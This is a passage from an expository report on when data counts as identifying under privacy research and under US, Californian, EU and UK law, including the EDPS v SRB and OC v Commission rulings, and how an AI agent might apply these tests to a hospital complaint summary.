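A more serious objection is that people may only look unique because the datasets are small. Khaled El Emam, who led the review of re-identification attacks, used a study of credit card data to estimate that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, show that this method assumes everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person, so it always gives the lowest possible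 estimate. When they applied it to 200,000 people in their own phone data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%.

The paper's model estimates that four points would uniquely identify 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper also proves that, if people move independently of one another, the share is at least 22%, which would still be 13 million people.

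#### Does what others know keep growing?

A detail can become identifying after its release, as DNA markers have. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* gives the example of Craig Venter, a geneticist who has published his own genome. About 157,681 people in the United States share his birth year, state and sex. But men usually inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father, so once enough other people had uploaded their markers to genealogy databases, Venter's markers could be linked to his surname. A search on a people-finding website for that surname and the other three details returned two records, one of them his.

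More outside information doesn't always help, however. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found that matching photographs to genomes rarely worked, even though DNA influences how people look and photographs of faces are common online. Matching still rarely worked when the researchers used people's actual visible traits instead of predicting them from the photographs.

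Identifying a person also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Rocher and colleagues (2025) forecast that software that recognises authors by their writing style would work well among a small set of known forum members, but would identify only a few unusual writers among all the internet users in a country.

#### Do most attackers know only demographics?

Defenders of lists can accept all this and still argue that a short, incomplete list is usually good enough in practice. They say that most people who might attack a dataset have only common facts such as age, sex and address, and that experts are good at judging what else is available.

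*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* provides some evidence for this. The researchers used physical activity records from a US health survey, with protected health information removed, and tried to match about 4,700 adults' activity on some days with their activity on others. They succeeded for around 95% of the adults when they also had a fuller set of demographic details, but for only 32% when they had just age and sex. So matching depends heavily on ordinary demographics, and coarsening them protects many people, as it did in Golle's calculations. Still, 32% is a lot for a searcher who knows only someone's age, sex and pattern of movement, and a company that runs a step-counting scheme for its staff may know all three.

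The claim about experts is harder to defend. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examines student records from edX, an online learning platform. Harvard and MIT had published the records after experts made them k-anonymous, with k set to 5, to comply with US student privacy law. Cohen re-identified only three students, but did so using LinkedIn, a common source of information about people's education and careers, and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable.

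The objection also mostly concerns strangers. A list of quasi-identifiers is a prediction about what a particular audience knows. A prediction that is accurate for a stranger with a voter list can be wrong for the nurse's colleagues, who know about her leave but perhaps not her birth date.

#### Putting every detail on the list

Another option is to treat every column as a quasi-identifier. Nobody then has to guess what outsiders know, and since no sensitive column is left, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity. But k people must now have identical records in every column. That may be possible for a small table, but de-identifying location data this way would mean finding k people with the same movements, or blurring the data until k people matched. Other researchers k-anonymised an artificial dataset to show that it could be done. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied, in *Response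 to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, that this dataset looked nothing like modern data with many details about each person.

Cohen found that even this strict version can leak. Suppose the publisher of a 2-anonymous table has blanked the yes-or-no column "retired" for two otherwise identical records. If both people or neither had been retired, the records would already have matched and the publisher would have had no reason to blank anything, so a reader can conclude that exactly one of them is retired. Cohen proves that this kind of reasoning can recover large parts of the hidden data without any outside knowledge when the method coarsens values in fixed steps and never more than necessary. Cohen hadn't tried the attack on real de-identification software and knew of no package that guarantees to coarsen as little as possible, so the result is a stronger objection to the theory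 than to current practice.

The argument against fixed lists seems right, but lists are still useful. An agent that checks for names, birth dates and postcodes will catch many cases. It also has to consider who will read the text and what those readers already know.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person, so a publisher doesn't have to decide which details identify people. The publisher adds random noise to the results of a calculation, so that every possible result is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. For any two datasets that differ by one person's record, the probability of any set of results from one dataset may be at most e^ε times its probability from the other, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, including the nurse's letter in the files can make any result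 at most about 11% more likely.

If the hospital published the yearly number of complaints about night shifts in this way, a true count of 14 might appear as 9 or 21. A reader who knew about every other complaint still couldn't tell with any confidence whether the nurse had made one. This holds whatever the reader knows or later finds out, so the publisher doesn't need a list of quasi-identifiers. As Cohen notes, the publisher has to give up releasing one row for each real record.

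For the same reason, differential privacy doesn't help an agent that has to summarise a single letter. The summary would have to be almost the same as if the nurse had never written, so it couldn't report what she complained about. Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's data separately, but this makes any one person's result nearly uninformative, so it is useful only for averages over many people. The manager asked for an account of one complaint, so the agent still has to decide which details of the complaint to include.

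## What the law counts as identifiable

Privacy laws generally cover only information that identifies people, so lawmakers have to say when information no longer identifies anyone. Some rules list the details an organisation has to remove. Others set a standard, such as whether anyone could reasonably identify the person, and leave the organisation to judge each case. A list is easy to follow and check, but it always misses some identifying details. A standard can cover those too, but applying it requires knowing a lot about the world. The US rule on health data lets organisations use either approach.

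### The US health rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs what American hospitals, doctors and health insurers do with patients' information. Its privacy rule, as quoted by the InstaCode Institute, stops applying when there is "no reasonable basis to believe" that the information can identify someone. An organisation may choose either of two ways to meet this standard.

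The first is Safe Harbor, which lists eighteen kinds of detail that must be removed or made coarser. Most of the famous re-identified datasets would have failed it. Names, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, number plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs must all be removed. Dates can keep only the year, and ages of 90 and over become a single group. Places smaller than a state must also be removed, except that the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The list therefore already takes some account of how many people share the same details.

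Besides removing everything on the list, the organisation must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The US health department (HHS) explains in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has actual knowledge if a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, but not merely because its staff have read that researchers can re-identify health records.

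The last item on the list, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, also takes judgement. HHS gives the current president of the state university as an example. A program can find most of the other items by looking for patterns, but to catch an example like this it has to recognise that the job title fits only one person. HHS applies the same list to free text, and warns that a doctor's notes on a patient's history and way of life may give enough context to identify the patient.

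The second way is to have an expert determine that the risk is "very small" that "an anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the information, alone or with other reasonably available information (quoted in John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*). The expert must also document the analysis. According to Mondaq, the expert needs no particular degree or certificate. But the rule specifies "a person", so a language model's own estimate would probably not be enough.

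HHS suggests that the expert consider three properties of each detail. The first is whether it stays the same over time, as a birth date does and a blood sugar reading doesn't. The second is whether outsiders can find it next to a name, as they can in public registers but rarely in laboratory reports. The third is how few people share it. HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of Americans are unique by year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, compared with more than half by the fuller details that Sweeney used. It sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk, and it allows experts to put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public data change.

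### California's "reasonably linked"

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives examples of identifiers but does not limit personal information to them. Information is personal if it identifies or describes someone, or if it "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household". Including households makes this definition broader than most. The viewing history of a family's shared streaming account may count even if nobody can tell which family member watched what.

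A business can call data deidentified under the Act only if nobody can reasonably link the data to a consumer or use it to infer things about one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data that way, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and contractually bind everyone who receives the data. Two businesses could therefore hold identical files when only one has made these promises, so an agent can't confirm that a file is deidentified just by reading it.

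### The EU definition and the Breyer case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Someone is identifiable if they can be identified "directly or indirectly", for example by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Details not on this list can also identify someone.

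Recital 26 is one of the introductory notes that courts use to interpret the regulation. Under it, an organisation must consider all the means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available now and how it is developing.

The leading case is *Breyer* (2016), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under similar wording in an older law. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal government websites stored their visitors' internet addresses. These addresses changed with each connection, so the websites couldn't tell from an address who the visitor was. Only the visitor's internet provider could, and it wasn't allowed to tell them. But after a cyberattack, a website's operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from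 the provider. The Court held that if the operator had such a legal way to identify visitors, the addresses were personal data when the operator held them, even if the operator never did so.

The Court also said that an organisation can disregard a way of identifying someone if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

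The EDPB reads the exception for prohibited means fairly narrowly. Organisations can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence, for example, that nobody enforces the prohibition or that people have broken it in similar situations. In one example, a media company wants to share information that only its own files could link to people. Unlawful access to those files is a crime, but the company's network security is out of date and hackers have broken in before. The company therefore can't rely on the prohibition, and decides to upgrade its security before testing the data again. The EDPB also warns against treating a ban in a contract like a ban in law, since the parties can change or ignore a contract.

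Regulators apply the definition to data without names. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Italy's data protection authority had fined IQVIA, a health data company, over records the company called anonymous. The records came from 800 family doctors and included a fixed code for each patient, which the regulator said made re-identification possible. A fixed code lets anyone with the data link a patient's visits into one long history, and few people have the same history, as the Netflix ratings showed. The US rule is more relaxed about codes. It lets a hospital give each record a code so it can find the patient again, provided the code isn't based on information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key to itself.

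The EU definition may still change. The European Commission has proposed rewording it in a package of digital law reforms, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing text. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's definition when it left the EU. To apply it, the ICO tells organisations to imagine a motivated intruder, who wants to identify someone from the supposedly anonymous information, and to ask whether this person would probably succeed. (The regulator has been reviewing this guidance since Parliament passed a new data law in June 2025.)

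The intruder is reasonably competent but needn't be a specialist. They can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and they will also question people or advertise for anyone who knows something. The ICO's examples of intruders include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners, and its list of obvious sources includes church records, the local press and AI chatbots. An organisation can carry out the test itself or hire someone to do it, which makes the UK test more concrete than "means reasonably likely to be used".

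It is harder to establish what the intruder already knows. The ICO gives the example of a Mr B. Stevens, whose address anyone can look up in the electoral register. His neighbour also knows that he is in hospital, because his wife mentioned it. The ICO advises organisations to consider recorded facts like the address first, because it is easier to establish that a record exists than that somebody knows something. It wants organisations to have a reasonable basis for assuming personal knowledge. They have one in the nurse's case, because people who work on a ward know who has just come back from leave.

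Some judgements also need background knowledge that isn't in the data. The ICO shows a table of six COVID-19 patients, listing only each patient's age band and hospital area. If the table covers the first week of admissions in part of South London, the patient in their twenties was unusual, because few young people were then in hospital with COVID-19, and a news report might be enough to identify them. Someone who knows nothing about the disease might not notice that this patient is unusual.

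Whether statistics identify people can also change from year to year. In another of the ICO's examples, a researcher asks a public authority every year for the same statistics about people on a programme, broken down by age, sex, religious belief and nationality. The authority releases them three times and refuses the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, an event involving them had been in the news, and the media had published more about them. An agent that reused the previous year's decision would have released data that identified people.

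### The EDPB's draft procedure

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which will replace advice from 2014, turn the EU standard into a sequence of steps. The consultation has closed, but the EDPB had not published a final version by early December. The law firm Freshfields expects the final version to keep the essence of the draft (*Anonymous or not?*, 2026).

#### Two questions

An organisation first asks whether the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The nurse's summary relates to her through its content because it describes what happened to her. A car's service record is about a car, but it also relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge how productive he is. Taxi locations collected to plan better routes relate to the drivers because they show who is taking a break. An agent that sees only the file may not know how the garage or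 the taxi company uses it.

Information that relates to a person is personal data if that person is identified or identifiable. If nobody has identified the person yet, the organisation considers how somebody might do it, which can be as simple as reading the document or as elaborate as hiring a specialist. The Board expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. The person is not identifiable if the chance of success is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. That chance can differ between readers, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), and the next section discusses whose point of view matters.

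If the answer to either question is "no", the information is anonymous. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as with a file full of email addresses. For harder cases, the Board offers three technical criteria.

#### Three criteria

**No Record Isolation** means that the data contains no unique combination of details about one person, such as the black suit and the dog in the Board's street scene. A program can check a table for this by counting, as in the test for k-anonymity with k = 2. It has to treat all rows known to be about the same person as one record.

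For ordinary writing the criterion is much less useful, because a summary of one person's complaint will nearly always fail, however vague it is.

**No Linkage** means that nobody can connect a record to one in another dataset that is certainly or very likely about the same person (Inside Privacy, 2026). Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, describes a shop that deletes its customers' names but keeps each purchase's date, postcode and product type. If a partner's loyalty scheme has the same details next to names, the shop's data fails this criterion. Answers to an opinion poll will probably pass if they come without demographic details, because nobody has recorded those people's opinions anywhere else. An agent applying the criterion has to know which other datasets exist, and it can't learn about the loyalty scheme from the shop's file.

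**No Inference** means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depend on the data, not just on general knowledge. Suppose a company publishes its engineers' total pay, €550,000, and an internal report shows that five of the six earn €480,000 between them. Both figures are totals, but anyone who has seen both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

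A bank's loan records can pass this criterion even if they help the bank predict that a new applicant won't repay, because the applicant was never in the records and the prediction is based on other people. When it is less clear where a conclusion comes from, the Board suggests producing the data again without the person's record. If the conclusion follows just as well, it didn't come from their data. Differential privacy uses much the same comparison. Without the nurse's letter there would be no summary, so a colleague who works out from the summary that she complained has learned this from her data.

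#### What happens after a failure

Data that passes all three criteria can safely count as anonymous. Data that fails one isn't automatically personal, but the organisation has to look further. *Anonymisation After SRB*, by digidata, warns against treating singling out as a "magic word" that ends the analysis. The organisation still has to answer the harder question of whether anyone can realistically use a unique record to tell the person apart.

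If someone can link a table to a second dataset by sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode, the table fails the No Linkage criterion. But if several people share those three details, and the second dataset adds nothing that tells them apart, the link alone doesn't identify anyone. The organisation then tests the combined data against the three criteria again.

Certainty matters at this stage too. The Board gives the example of someone who uses a large employer's data to estimate every employee's salary. The method works for only one employee, and the person using it can't tell which, so it doesn't identify that employee. If they could tell, that one success would mean the dataset wasn't anonymous, because a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected.

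For the nurse's summary, this further analysis is short, because her colleagues can read the hospital's website.

### Do motives matter?

The UK test assumes that somebody wants to identify the person. The Board does not assume this, and it warns organisations not to rely on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. Someone may also identify a person by accident or because outside circumstances force them to.

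In practice the two approaches mostly agree, because the hospital can't argue under either that nobody would bother to find out who the nurse is. They differ more over people who aren't trying to identify her. A colleague who reads the summary isn't an intruder and has no particular motive, but she recognises the nurse immediately. The Board's wording clearly covers this colleague. An assessor who follows the UK test could overlook her by considering only a determined stranger searching online, although the ICO's own example of an employee who recognises a colleague in an absence statistic shows that this would be a mistake.

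Both regulators still give some weight to motive. The ICO asks for more care when someone is more likely to try to identify people, and says that an intruder might even commit crimes to get valuable data. The Board weighs what the identified data would be worth to someone against the cost and risk of identifying it.

The US expert test differs more sharply from the European ones because it concerns what an anticipated recipient could do. The Board's list of people who might need to be considered includes rogue employees and cybercriminals, who are not anticipated recipients.

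### One text, two results

Suppose a hospital in Maine wants to send this to a national safety newsletter:

*A 58-year-old ferry captain in Maine lost two fingers in a winch in 2025. A blood test showed that he had been drinking.*

Under Safe Harbor, the state and the year can stay, and so can the age, because it is below 90. Occupations and injuries aren't on the list of identifiers to remove. Maine has several ferries, so the captain's job isn't unique, and a clerk could reasonably decide that the item on unique characteristics doesn't apply either. If nobody at the hospital has thought about who might recognise him, the hospital probably has no actual knowledge that the text identifies him, so the text passes.

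The text almost certainly fails the EU standard. It relates to the captain and describes only him. A local newspaper may have named him when it reported the accident. His crew and regular passengers can recognise him without the newspaper, because they see his hand every morning, and they now learn that he had been drinking. Identifying him takes them no time or money, and no law forbids it. A careful expert applying the US rule might well reject the text too, but the hospital doesn't have to consult one.

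The results can also diverge the other way:

*A patient born on 3 March sprained an ankle in California in 2025.*

This fails Safe Harbor because it gives the day and month of birth. But more than 100,000 Californians share that birthday, and probably hundreds of them sprain an ankle in any year. Under the EU standard the sentence is very likely anonymous. An agent that applied only the list would therefore miss the captain and wrongly flag the sprained ankle.

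A program can do some of the steps in these tests without understanding the text, but most need more than that:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Remove names, numbers, full dates and small places (US list) | Mostly mechanical, though nicknames and misspellings are harder |
| Notice any other unique characteristic (US list) | Knowing that only one person fits |
| Confirm no actual knowledge (US list) | Knowing what people in the organisation know |
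| Check promises and contracts (California) | Facts about the business that aren't in the data |
| Decide whether the information relates to a person (EU) | Easy for a letter, but for objects and totals it depends on how someone will use them |
| No Record Isolation (EU) | Mechanical for a table, uninformative for a single letter |
| No Linkage (EU) | Knowing what other datasets contain |
| No Inference (EU) | Reasoning, and often outside information |
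| Try to identify the person (UK) | Partly a web search, partly asking people |
| Decide whether the remaining risk is small enough (all) | Judgement about readers, cost and law |

The last step would be difficult even for an agent that had all the facts. HHS allows a "very small" risk, the Board an "insignificant" one, and the ICO a "sufficiently remote" one, but none of them sets a numerical limit. An agent that knew exactly three nurses fit the summary would still have to decide whether that made the risk of identification low enough.

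## Whose means of identification count

The hospital can tell who wrote the complaint because it has the letter, while a reader abroad probably can't. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the same text can be personal data when one organisation holds it and anonymous when another does.

On the absolute view, information is personal data for everyone who holds it if anyone can identify the person. On the relative view, whether it is personal data depends on who holds it. The disagreement matters most for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and the key linking them is kept separately. If a hospital sends coded blood results to a laboratory that will never see the key, the laboratory holds personal data on the absolute view but may not on the relative view.

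The best argument for the absolute view is that the relative view creates a loophole. If the results stop being personal data when the laboratory receives them, the laboratory could publish them or send them abroad without following privacy law, even if somebody else could work out whose they are. Recital 26 also gives the absolute view some support, since it refers to identification by the organisation "or by another person" without specifying which person.

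The best argument for the relative view is that the absolute view imposes duties nobody can carry out. The laboratory can't tell a patient that it is using her results if it has no way of finding out who she is. The test in EU law also depends on which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, and it would have little point if the existence of a key always made the data personal.

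### The shareholders' comments

The leading case on this is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, a process for winding up or selling a bank outside ordinary insolvency. Shareholders and some creditors lost their investments, and the SRB had to decide whether to compensate them. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated for the SRB whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. The SRB then invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment.

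Investors first registered with proof of their identity and of what they had owned. Those who qualified received a personal link to an online form with seven questions. 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, and the system gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the SRB sent Deloitte the 1,104 comments that concerned its valuation. Deloitte received the codes but no names, and only one copy of each duplicated comment.

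Only the SRB could use the codes to find out who had written a comment. It had created them so it could prove in court that it had considered every comment. Even the SRB staff who read the comments couldn't see the key, and Deloitte never had access to the register of names.

Investors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The SRB had to disclose who would receive people's personal data, but its privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. The EDPS disagreed and found a breach in 2020, but imposed no penalty because the SRB had taken many precautions.

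The SRB then went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and won in 2023. It held that the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte could identify the investors, and that the EDPS couldn't simply assume that an opinion relates to the person who expressed it. The EDPS appealed. In its oral argument, the EDPS (2025) said that the viewpoint of the organisation in charge of the data came first, and that separating it from Deloitte's was "wholly artificial and not objective".

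On 4 September 2025 the CJEU partly agreed with each side. It held that a personal opinion always relates to its author, as the EDPS had argued. But it rejected the absolute view that coded data is personal data "in all cases and for every person" just because a key exists.

Coded data can be anonymous for a recipient only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify people in some other way, such as by comparing the data with other information. The CJEU did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. An investor who began a comment with "As the former manager of your branch in Lugo" might have identified himself even to a recipient who could not undo the coding.

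The CJEU could leave that open because it judged the duty to inform from the SRB's perspective. An organisation has to give people this information when it collects their data, partly so that they can decide whether to hand the data over. Deloitte hadn't received anything when an investor filled in the form, so what Deloitte could later work out couldn't determine what the SRB had to tell the investor. The SRB had all the information it needed to identify who wrote the comments, so the comments were personal data and the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte.

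This seems right. Deloitte was assessing criticism of its own valuation, and an investor might well have wanted to know that before writing, even if Deloitte would never see her name.

The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to consider the SRB's remaining argument, about good administration, but the General Court never ruled on it. LaCasse's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* reports that the parties agreed to end the case and that the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025. The CJEU's judgment still stands, and an EDPS official called it "fully valid and binding".

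### How far the ruling goes

Chiara (2026), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, reads the judgment as a victory for the relative view. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it doesn't mean that deleting names makes data anonymous for everyone else. The digital-rights network EDRi points out in *When data relate to us* that the SRB's data was unusual because the SRB had grouped the comments as well as coded them. Most coded datasets keep each person's records together, and their holders can often identify people without a key.

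Two national courts dealt with more typical data in February 2026. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a ruling by France's highest administrative court on GERS, a company that held data on 13.4 million medical consultations under 4 million patient codes. The records gave each patient's age, sex, illnesses and prescriptions, with the date and sometimes the exact time of the visit. The French regulator had found that anyone with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct a patient's path through the health system. The court held that the data was personal even though nobody had identified a patient.

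The other case, in the UK, was about data security. Hackers had attacked the retailer DSG and affected more than 5.6 million payment cards, in most cases getting only the card number and expiry date. DSG argued that the hackers couldn't tell whose cards these were, so it had no duty to protect the numbers from them. The Court of Appeal rejected this. DSG could identify its customers, so it had to protect their data whether or not a thief could identify them too. (The case fell under a British law from 1998, but the court discussed *EDPS v SRB* with approval.)

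Whose means of identification count therefore depends partly on the duty in question. An organisation's own ability to identify people determines whether it must inform them and keep their data safe. What it can safely publish depends on whether readers could identify the people concerned.

### A press release without a name

The CJEU had considered readers in an earlier case, *OC v Commission*, which it decided in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about a researcher it accused of misusing a grant. It didn't name her, but it included these details:

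- She was a woman, Greek, a scientist and young.
- She led the project, which supposedly involved more than 40 researchers from around the world.
- The grant was about €1.1 million and came from the European Research Council's executive agency.
- A university in Greece hosted the project, and her father worked there.

A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. She sued, and in 2022 the General Court ruled against her. It held that the press release did not allow an average reader to identify her. The journalist was not an average reader, because he specialised in science and already knew about her.

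The CJEU overturned this ruling. Press releases are written partly for journalists, so a court can't leave them out when considering a release's readers. People who worked in the same field and knew her career could also recognise her without much effort.

Readers who had never heard of her could identify her too. The agency's website described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, listing details such as the project manager's name, the host institution and the size of the grant. The CJEU didn't consider reading 70 descriptions and running a few more searches a disproportionate effort, especially since an accusation of fraud makes people curious.

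She didn't have to prove that anyone had identified her, because the law requires only that she be identifiable. Although the journalist had identified her, the CJEU still had to consider whether the means of identifying her were reasonably likely to be used.

OLAF knew her name throughout, which would have settled the case on the absolute view. The CJEU instead considered whether readers could identify her, and later cited this approach in *EDPS v SRB* as support for the relative view. The relative view can be quite strict, because it requires an organisation to consider its best-informed likely readers and not just a typical one.

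The case then returned to the General Court, which in October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000. Wahl (2025), in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, explains that the award also covered OLAF's suggestion that she was guilty. Greek courts have since found her innocent. The General Court thought the public needed the size of the grant to understand OLAF's work, but not her age, nationality, gender or father's job. Without the country and these personal details, a reader would have had far more than 70 projects to search.

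### The EDPB's draft rules on viewpoint

The EDPB's draft guidelines turn these judgments into more general rules. An organisation first asks for whom it wants the data to be anonymous. If it plans to give the data to others for their own use, it generally considers what those recipients could do to identify people. It can leave out anyone who has no access to the data and isn't likely to get it. Two further rules limit how much an organisation can gain from the relative view.

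#### Working on someone else's behalf

When one party processes data on another's behalf, the other party's means of identification determine whether the data is personal. In the EDPB's example, a shop sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The shop decides what the analysis is for and can identify the customers, so the extracts are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency couldn't identify anyone itself. The EDPB's reason is that organisations could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing their work. But if a research institute receives patient records from a hospital and decides for itself how to study them, the institute's own means of identification count.

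It is less clear how this rule fits with *EDPS v SRB*. Deloitte worked for the SRB under contract, yet the CJEU accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. Deloitte's role as an independent valuer may explain the difference, but the CJEU didn't discuss this. The EDPB bases its rule mainly on the purpose of the law, so a court could still adopt a different one.

#### Passing data on

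The other rule covers data that its holder is likely to share. Suppose the research institute can't identify any patients but is reasonably likely to share the records with an insurer. If the institute can't rule out that the insurer could identify the patients, perhaps by matching admission dates to its claims, the records are personal data for that transfer and for the insurer afterwards. They also indirectly become personal data for the institute.

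The CJEU uses this rule, which follows passages in *EDPS v SRB*, to address the loophole. Data may be anonymous to a recipient without the key, but that recipient can't freely give it to someone who can identify the people in it.

The CJEU said that "impersonal" data can become personal when an organisation makes it available to someone who can identify a person from it. Lawyers disagree about how often this rule applies. Stalla-Bourdillon expects it to matter only in a few situations, such as when data that didn't seem to be about people is combined with data that is, or when an attacker obtains data that an organisation never meant to share. The EDPB applies it to any reasonably likely transfer. The EDPB's version protects people better, but "cannot be ruled out" is a demanding test for anyone who doesn't know what data recipients already have.

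### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission supported the SRB in court, and two months after the judgment it proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as amending privacy, cookie, data-sharing and AI rules to reduce costs for businesses.

Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. This is close to what the CJEU held, and Chiara treats the proposal as an attempt to write recent judgments into law. But the text also provided that information wouldn't become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. That is hard to reconcile with what the CJEU said about passing data on,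 and it would reopen part of the loophole, because the institute could treat the coded records as anonymous even if it expected to share them with the insurer.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in early 2026. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, they also objected that the Commission could in effect decide "when and for whom information is considered personal data" through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law. They argued that only independent regulators, supervised by the courts, should apply the definition.

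National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also rejected the Commission's approach in a document dated 20 February. Their formal position of October 2026 keeps the current definition and, as White reports, adds standards for pseudonymisation.

The European Parliament doesn't appear to have adopted a position by early December. The campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments that members had proposed to the package's privacy rules (*Ranking*, 2026). On 19 November a coalition including the French human rights league LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The current definition, as the CJEU interpreted it, applies until Parliament and the governments agree on a different one.

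### Applying the rules to an agent

Neither judgment concerned an AI agent, so what follows is reasoning from the rules and not settled law.

An agent is software that an organisation uses, not a legal party, so there is no legal reason to ask whether data is anonymous "for the agent". Suppose the hospital's agent opens a spreadsheet of sick leave that lists staff numbers but no names. The agent can't look up the numbers, but the personnel department can. The spreadsheet is therefore personal data for the hospital, and the agent should handle it that way. Under the EDPB's draft, the same is true if an outside company runs the agent on the hospital's behalf.

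If the agent does not know whether anyone has a key, it should usually assume that somebody does, because people rarely give records individual codes unless they want to find them again. The SRB's codes existed for that purpose. The key might be in a department the agent has never dealt with. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that regulators have traditionally assessed an organisation as a whole, which makes it hard to call data anonymous in one office when another office has the names. She thinks draft guidelines on sharing search-engine data may point towards giving more weight to strict internal barriers. An agent could rely on such a barrier only if it knew that the barrier existed and worked.

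Knowing who will read the agent's output is often harder. A manager who asks for "a short summary for the team" may paste it into a newsletter the next day. The agent can ask where the text is going. If it can't ask, it can check who has access to the folder it is writing to and consider whether those people are likely to share the text. It shouldn't assume that every document will reach everybody, or it will raise false alarms about notes that never leave a locked personnel file.

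An agent also has to distinguish the hospital's viewpoint from the readers', because confusing them can cause either kind of error. If it assumes a summary is anonymous because it can't tell who wrote the letter, it will miss identifications that any colleague could make. And it will refuse to publish even "Several staff raised concerns about night shifts" if it assumes that no summary can be anonymous because the hospital can always trace one back to a letter.

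### The nurse's three readers

A colleague on the nurse's ward will recognise her immediately, so the summary is clearly personal data for this reader. Recognising her takes less work than identifying the researcher in *OC v Commission*, whose colleagues had to connect several facts about a grant.

A stranger in another country has nobody on the ward to ask, and the staff page is unlikely to show which nurses have been on leave. If only this reader's means count, the risk may well be small enough to ignore, unless the nurse has posted dated photographs of her baby under her own name.

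A local journalist falls between the two. A complaint about a hospital is likely to interest the press, as the accusation of fraud did, and a list of paediatric nurses is probably shorter than the agency's list of 70 projects. But the agency's list gave project managers' names and grant sizes, so a reader could check a guess from the list alone. The journalist would need more to check a guess, such as the baby photographs or a phone call to someone on the ward. The CJEU accepted that journalists investigate, and a phone call is well within their normal work. The summary is therefore probably personal data for the journalist too.

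All three can read the hospital's website, so a stranger's difficulty in identifying the person doesn't help the hospital. If an agent searched the web as a stranger would and found nobody, it would have tested the summary on the wrong reader.

The result might be different if the hospital emailed the summary only to a researcher abroad running her own study of night work. She would judge from her own position whether the summary identified anyone, and it could be anonymous for her even though the hospital still had the letter. But if she was likely to quote it in an article that nurses at the hospital might read, the rule on passing data on would apply, and the summary would be personal data for her as well. To judge this correctly before sending the summary, the hospital's agent would have to know how she planned to use it.

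## Whether models notice the details that identify someone

Before an agent can work out who would recognise the nurse, it has to notice what they would recognise her by. Researchers have tested language models on this with tables, where every detail has a heading, and with ordinary writing, where a telling detail can be anywhere. In all of these tests they told the model what to look for. (A later section covers agents that have to think of it themselves.)

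### Columns in a table

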